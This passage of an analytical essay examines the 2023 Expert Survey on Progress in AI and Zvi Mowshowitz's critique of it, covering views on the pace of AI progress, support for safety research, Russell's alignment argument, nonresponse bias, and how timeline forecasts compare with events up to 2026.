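Despite worries about disaster, respondents were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. The team asked 675 of them which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Mowshowitz describes support for slowing down as "a tiny bit negative", but the gap between slower and faster is only about one standard error, so an even split between the two fits the data just as well.

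He thinks this makes sense if, and only if, advanced AI is far off. Slowing down between 2024 and 2029 would do little to prepare for machines that arrive in 2047. He proposes a rough rule based on when a person expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses much as the survey uses HLMI:

- If AGI could plausibly arrive within about ten years, slow down.
- If it is highly unlikely within ten years but possible within 25, keep roughly the current pace and lay the groundwork for slowing down later.
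- If it is almost certainly more than 25 years away, speed up for now, since fears about more ordinary AI are mostly overblown.

The rule is sensible, but the survey's forecasts do not support the way he applies it. His first condition is whether AGI is *plausible* within ten years, whereas 2047 is the year by which the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance. The same forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and, in Adamczewski's reanalysis, 20% by 2031. A 20% chance within eight years is too high to call "highly unlikely", so by Mowshowitz's rule, someone who believed the combined forecast would have had reason to slow down in 2023.

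Mowshowitz's "only if" is also too strong. Someone who expects HLMI soon might still prefer faster progress because they think the danger is small and the benefits large, and someone who expects it late might prefer slower progress because they worry about surveillance or misinformation. He wanted to see how answers about pace varied with answers about dates, which would show how many people reason as he does.

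### Safety research and Russell's problem

Respondents agreed much more about safety research. Of 1,329 respondents, 70% thought society should prioritize it more or much more, 22% thought the current level was about right, and 8% wanted less. Support had grown from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and hardly changed after that. Mowshowitz calls this a bright spot, but he cannot see why anyone would think more safety work is bad for the world.

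A reader of his post gave one possible reason. Even if the research does not make AI safer, people could use it to lobby for harmful policies or for rules that protect established companies from competitors. This is a reason to care about the quality of the research and how people use it, and it applies most directly to policy research, one of the survey's examples of safety work. The survey defined safety research as any research mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks, so the 70% includes people who want more work on reliability or interpretability, and does not measure support for research on extinction specifically.

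The answers about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, disappointed Mowshowitz more. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine that pursues an objective may push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme, so that, as with King Midas, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Only 13% called this one of the most important problems in the field, which Mowshowitz considers one of the survey's most absurd results. He also noticed that the figure had been 21% a year earlier, and the results that AI Impacts published in 2022 confirm it:

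| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |

Mowshowitz wonders whether the fall is noise, but that is unlikely if about as many people answered this question in 2022 as answered that year's question on safety research (263). The drop would then be around three standard errors. Still, the problem lost little support overall. The share who dismissed it also fell, from 18% to 14%, and the two answers in between gained. This fits his other suggestion, that researchers were trying to sound more moderate.

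Mowshowitz says that in the follow-up questions, estimates of the problem's difficulty and of the value of working on it both rose modestly, but only the estimates of value rose. The share of respondents who called working on it less valuable than working on other problems fell from 40% to 30%. In both years 57% called the problem harder than others, and the share choosing "much harder" fell from 26% to 21%.

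Another reader defended the low figure of 13% by arguing that a problem is important only if researchers have a reasonable way to attack it, however serious its consequences. By that standard, someone could believe that misaligned AI might be catastrophic and still not rank alignment among the field's most important problems. Respondents could better express such doubts in a separate question about the value of working on the problem today. On that question, 31% said such work was more valuable than work on other problems in AI, 39% said it was as valuable, and 30% said it was less valuable.

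## How much weight the survey's forecasts deserve

Mowshowitz accepts the survey's 2047 date and its finding that concern about extinction is widespread, but rejects the 2116 date, the ranking of harms and the "neutral" outcomes. He never states the rule he uses to choose, though it can be reasonable to keep some answers and drop others.

### Coherence or agreement

On a charitable reading, Mowshowitz rejects answers that are inconsistent with each other or with the survey's definitions. His three rejections all start from taking the definition of HLMI literally. He also uses this test to accept answers that do not obviously suit him. He calls the 2047 date "high", meaning later than he would expect, and he says the lack of support for slowing AI down makes sense for people who think AGI is far away.

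A less charitable reading is that Mowshowitz keeps the answers closest to his own views. The contradiction between 2047 and 2116 isn't enough to determine which date is wrong. To drop 2116 and keep 2047, he must also assume that researchers think more clearly about tasks than about jobs, and he offers no evidence for that. Someone who expected AI to stay limited for a century could use the same contradiction to drop 2047. The "neutral" answers contradict only his own picture of what HLMI would do, not anything else in the survey. He also handles contradictions inconsistently, reporting the conflicting extinction figures as a range but picking one of the two conflicting dates.

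A better rule would be to keep any conclusion that holds under every wording the team tried. Widespread concern meets this rule, because on each of the four questions between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 also meets it, since it appears for both HLMI and FAOL. The specific dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, do not. By this rule Mowshowitz is right about concern, but he should also have reported the dates as a range.

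Other forecasts give Mowshowitz some support for preferring 2047. Grace and colleagues list several based on people's judgment, including 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2039 from the forecasting website Metaculus, which had moved to 2031 by 2025. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and gets 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. These forecasts define advanced AI in different ways, but 2047 is within their range and 2116 is far outside it.

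### Moderate answers and missing correlations

Mowshowitz suspected that researchers were trying to sound "more moderate" in all their answers, perhaps because new people were entering the field and the topic was going mainstream. Two results fit this suspicion. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly. But answers to direct questions about extinction hardly changed, and in both years about a third of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research "much more".

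Newcomers are also an unlikely cause. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their field, 51% with ten or more, and 48% with twenty or more. If newer researchers are more worried, an influx of them should have pushed the numbers up.

Mowshowitz's suggestion that people give socially expected answers could also apply to the finding he values most, that researchers are concerned about extinction. Two widely publicised open letters may have made that concern respectable in 2023. But the extinction figures were stable from the 2022 survey, which came before both letters, and this is evidence against that explanation.

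One reader of the post thought the inconsistencies showed that respondents weren't taking the survey seriously and were mostly signalling their membership in a camp, such as the one that thinks AI is basically good. The mixed answers fit poorly with this explanation. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

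Mowshowitz asked for clarifying questions and correlations between answers, which would help settle such disputes. He wanted to know which expectations go with which worries, what had changed people's minds over the year, and what they think a world with fully automated labour would look like. Correlations could show, for example, whether people who gave extinction a 20% chance had only "a little concern" about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Asking one group about both HLMI and FAOL would show how many people still forecast a large gap between the two after seeing both definitions. But people tend to adjust a second answer to match their first, so the team would need to keep this group separate to preserve the comparison with earlier editions.

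### Experts in AI but not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues are cautious about their own results. They say that AI researchers know the technology well but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. They add that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. Respondents also disagreed so much that most of them cannot be close to the truth, though few seemed aware of how much they disagreed. Of the 671 people asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

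The average of many poor guesses can still be good if the errors cancel out, but averaging does not help when the wording of a question pushes everyone the same way. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a study by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people saw example odds for other unlikely events.

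This weakens the argument that concern about extinction does not depend on how the question is worded. The survey's four questions gave similar results, but none included example odds, so their agreement does not show whether such examples would have changed the answers. Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers' quantitative training may protect them from this effect. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. The team could test the effect directly by showing example odds to half of the respondents in a future edition.

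Karger and colleagues also asked participants in the 2022 tournament how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% for AI experts but only 0.38% for superforecasters, the people with the best general forecasting records. Although the settings were quite different, the AI experts' figure is close to the 5% that ESPAI respondents gave for the next hundred years, especially as the ESPAI question also covered disempowerment.

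### Who chose to answer

Most of the researchers the team contacted did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts had posted its announcement, argued that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey. The commenter also noted that many medical journals will not publish surveys with response rates below 60%.

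Another commenter replied by asking how large the bias could be. Suppose a share *q* of respondents are worried, and worried researchers are *k* times as likely to respond as the rest. The true share of worried researchers is then

$$p = \frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

About 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the true figure would be 18%. One commenter considered a threefold difference implausibly large because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and thought a factor of 1.5 was more realistic, which gives 31%. Unworried researchers could instead have been 1.5 times as likely to respond, in which case the true figure would be 50%.

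There is also a limit to how much nonresponse could have skewed the survey. Of the researchers contacted, 15% took part, and 40% of those expressed serious concern. Even if every worried researcher responded, they would make up 6% of everyone contacted. Serious concern would then be a minority view, but this case is implausibly extreme, and under any more realistic assumption Mowshowitz's claim that concern is mainstream still holds.

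Grace and colleagues looked for bias by using public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to take part. These differences would matter if the groups held different views, but most of the traits had no significant association with answers about HLMI. The median probability of extinction was 5% in both academia and industry. Respondents also rarely skipped questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it.

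These checks rule out some kinds of bias, but not the one that concerned the first commenter, because two researchers with the same job, country and citation count can still disagree about whether AI risk is worth 16 minutes of their time. The invitation e-mails also linked to earlier editions of the survey, so recipients could find out what it covered. The commenter proposed inviting a smaller random sample and paying them more, but a member of the team replied that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

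Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is better evidence that the survey didn't mostly attract people with a cause, since both numbers should be much higher if it had. A milder bias is still possible, because people can worry about AI without having thought about it at length.

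The same answers weaken the case for treating respondents as experts on these questions. Publishing at a leading conference shows that they know machine learning, but more than nine in ten had not thought a great deal about the date they were forecasting. Their answers are closer to the first impressions of well-informed people than to expert forecasts. This may also explain many of the contradictions that Mowshowitz found, because people without a settled view are more easily swayed by how a question is worded.

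### Forecasts against events

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the forecasts for 32 narrow milestones from the survey's first edition. He judged that AI had met ten of them by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, although another copy of Levermore's analysis gives 0.21. Making all their timelines 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened their score.

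This result is respectable but not impressive. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers were good at predicting how many milestones AI would meet, but only a little better than this forecaster at predicting which ones. Levermore found that progress had been faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing. His method rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made their score slightly worse.

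The 2023 forecasts have already missed badly in mathematics. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance that AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years, and that it could solve a long-standing problem within 27 years, by 2050. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

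The survey's milestone requires AI to solve such a problem "without more input from humans". This proof may not strictly meet it, because Mowshowitz's November 2026 post, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Alpöge guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems by October. According to another of Mowshowitz's posts, *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which is much closer to what the survey described. The milestone about publishable theorems is harder to judge, because it also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself.

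One early success does not refute a forecast that gave a 50% chance by a later date, because that forecast also gave some chance of earlier success. The survey counted a task as "feasible" once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, so a result in late 2026 implies feasibility by late 2025, about two years after the survey. If the forecast follows a gamma curve that reaches 50% after 27 years, the chance within two years is 2% with a shape parameter of 1.5 and 5% with a shape parameter of 1. These curves are illustrations, and the survey's averaged curve may have given a higher chance. An event with a 2% to 5% chance is surprising, but a few such events are likely among 39 milestones.

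A pattern across many milestones would be stronger evidence. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the milestones independent, AI should meet about half of the 39 before their 50% dates, and meeting 30 or more early would be very unlikely. But the milestones are not independent, because one general improvement in AI can bring many of them forward together. Counting only the milestones met early would also make any set of forecasts look too slow, because a milestone with a 50% date of 2050 can be early by 2026 but cannot yet be late. A fair test would compare the number met so far with the number the forecasts implied would be met by now, as Levermore did.

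That test would have to cover physical work as well as software and mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of building a payment website and of fine-tuning a language model by 2028, of replicating a machine learning paper within 12 years, and of installing the wiring in a new house within 17. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence about whether AI can install wiring. A commenter on the AI Impacts announcement pointed out another difficulty, which comes from the definition of "feasible". A success can show that a forecast was too late, but if no one has done the task, it is hard to show that the forecast was too early, because a lab might have been able to do it and chosen not to.

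Todd provides broader evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress. He compared 18 months of progress with predictions by several groups, using questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel among others. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected AI's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task it can complete reliably, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached three hours in April.

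These questions overlap, so they are not many separate tests, and the panel's experts are not the survey's respondents. But the survey's later forecasts for mathematics were no better at anticipating the breakthrough. Todd reports that in the edition with data from December 2024, the median estimate for solving a Millennium Prize-level problem was about 2054, slightly later than the 2050 date from 2023, even though researchers had another year of progress to learn from.

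Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This is a reason to take seriously the survey's instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", because AI's abilities can improve much faster than the economy changes.

The record so far suggests that 2047 is more likely to be too late than too early, at least for intellectual work, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the date was "high". It does not show how much too late, since HLMI also requires machines to master every physical task. There is no comparable record for extinction forecasts. The superforecasters' mistakes in predicting AI benchmarks are a reason to doubt their 0.38% estimate if they chose it because they expected AI to advance slowly, but have little bearing on it if they chose it because they think people would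 keep control of even very capable AI.
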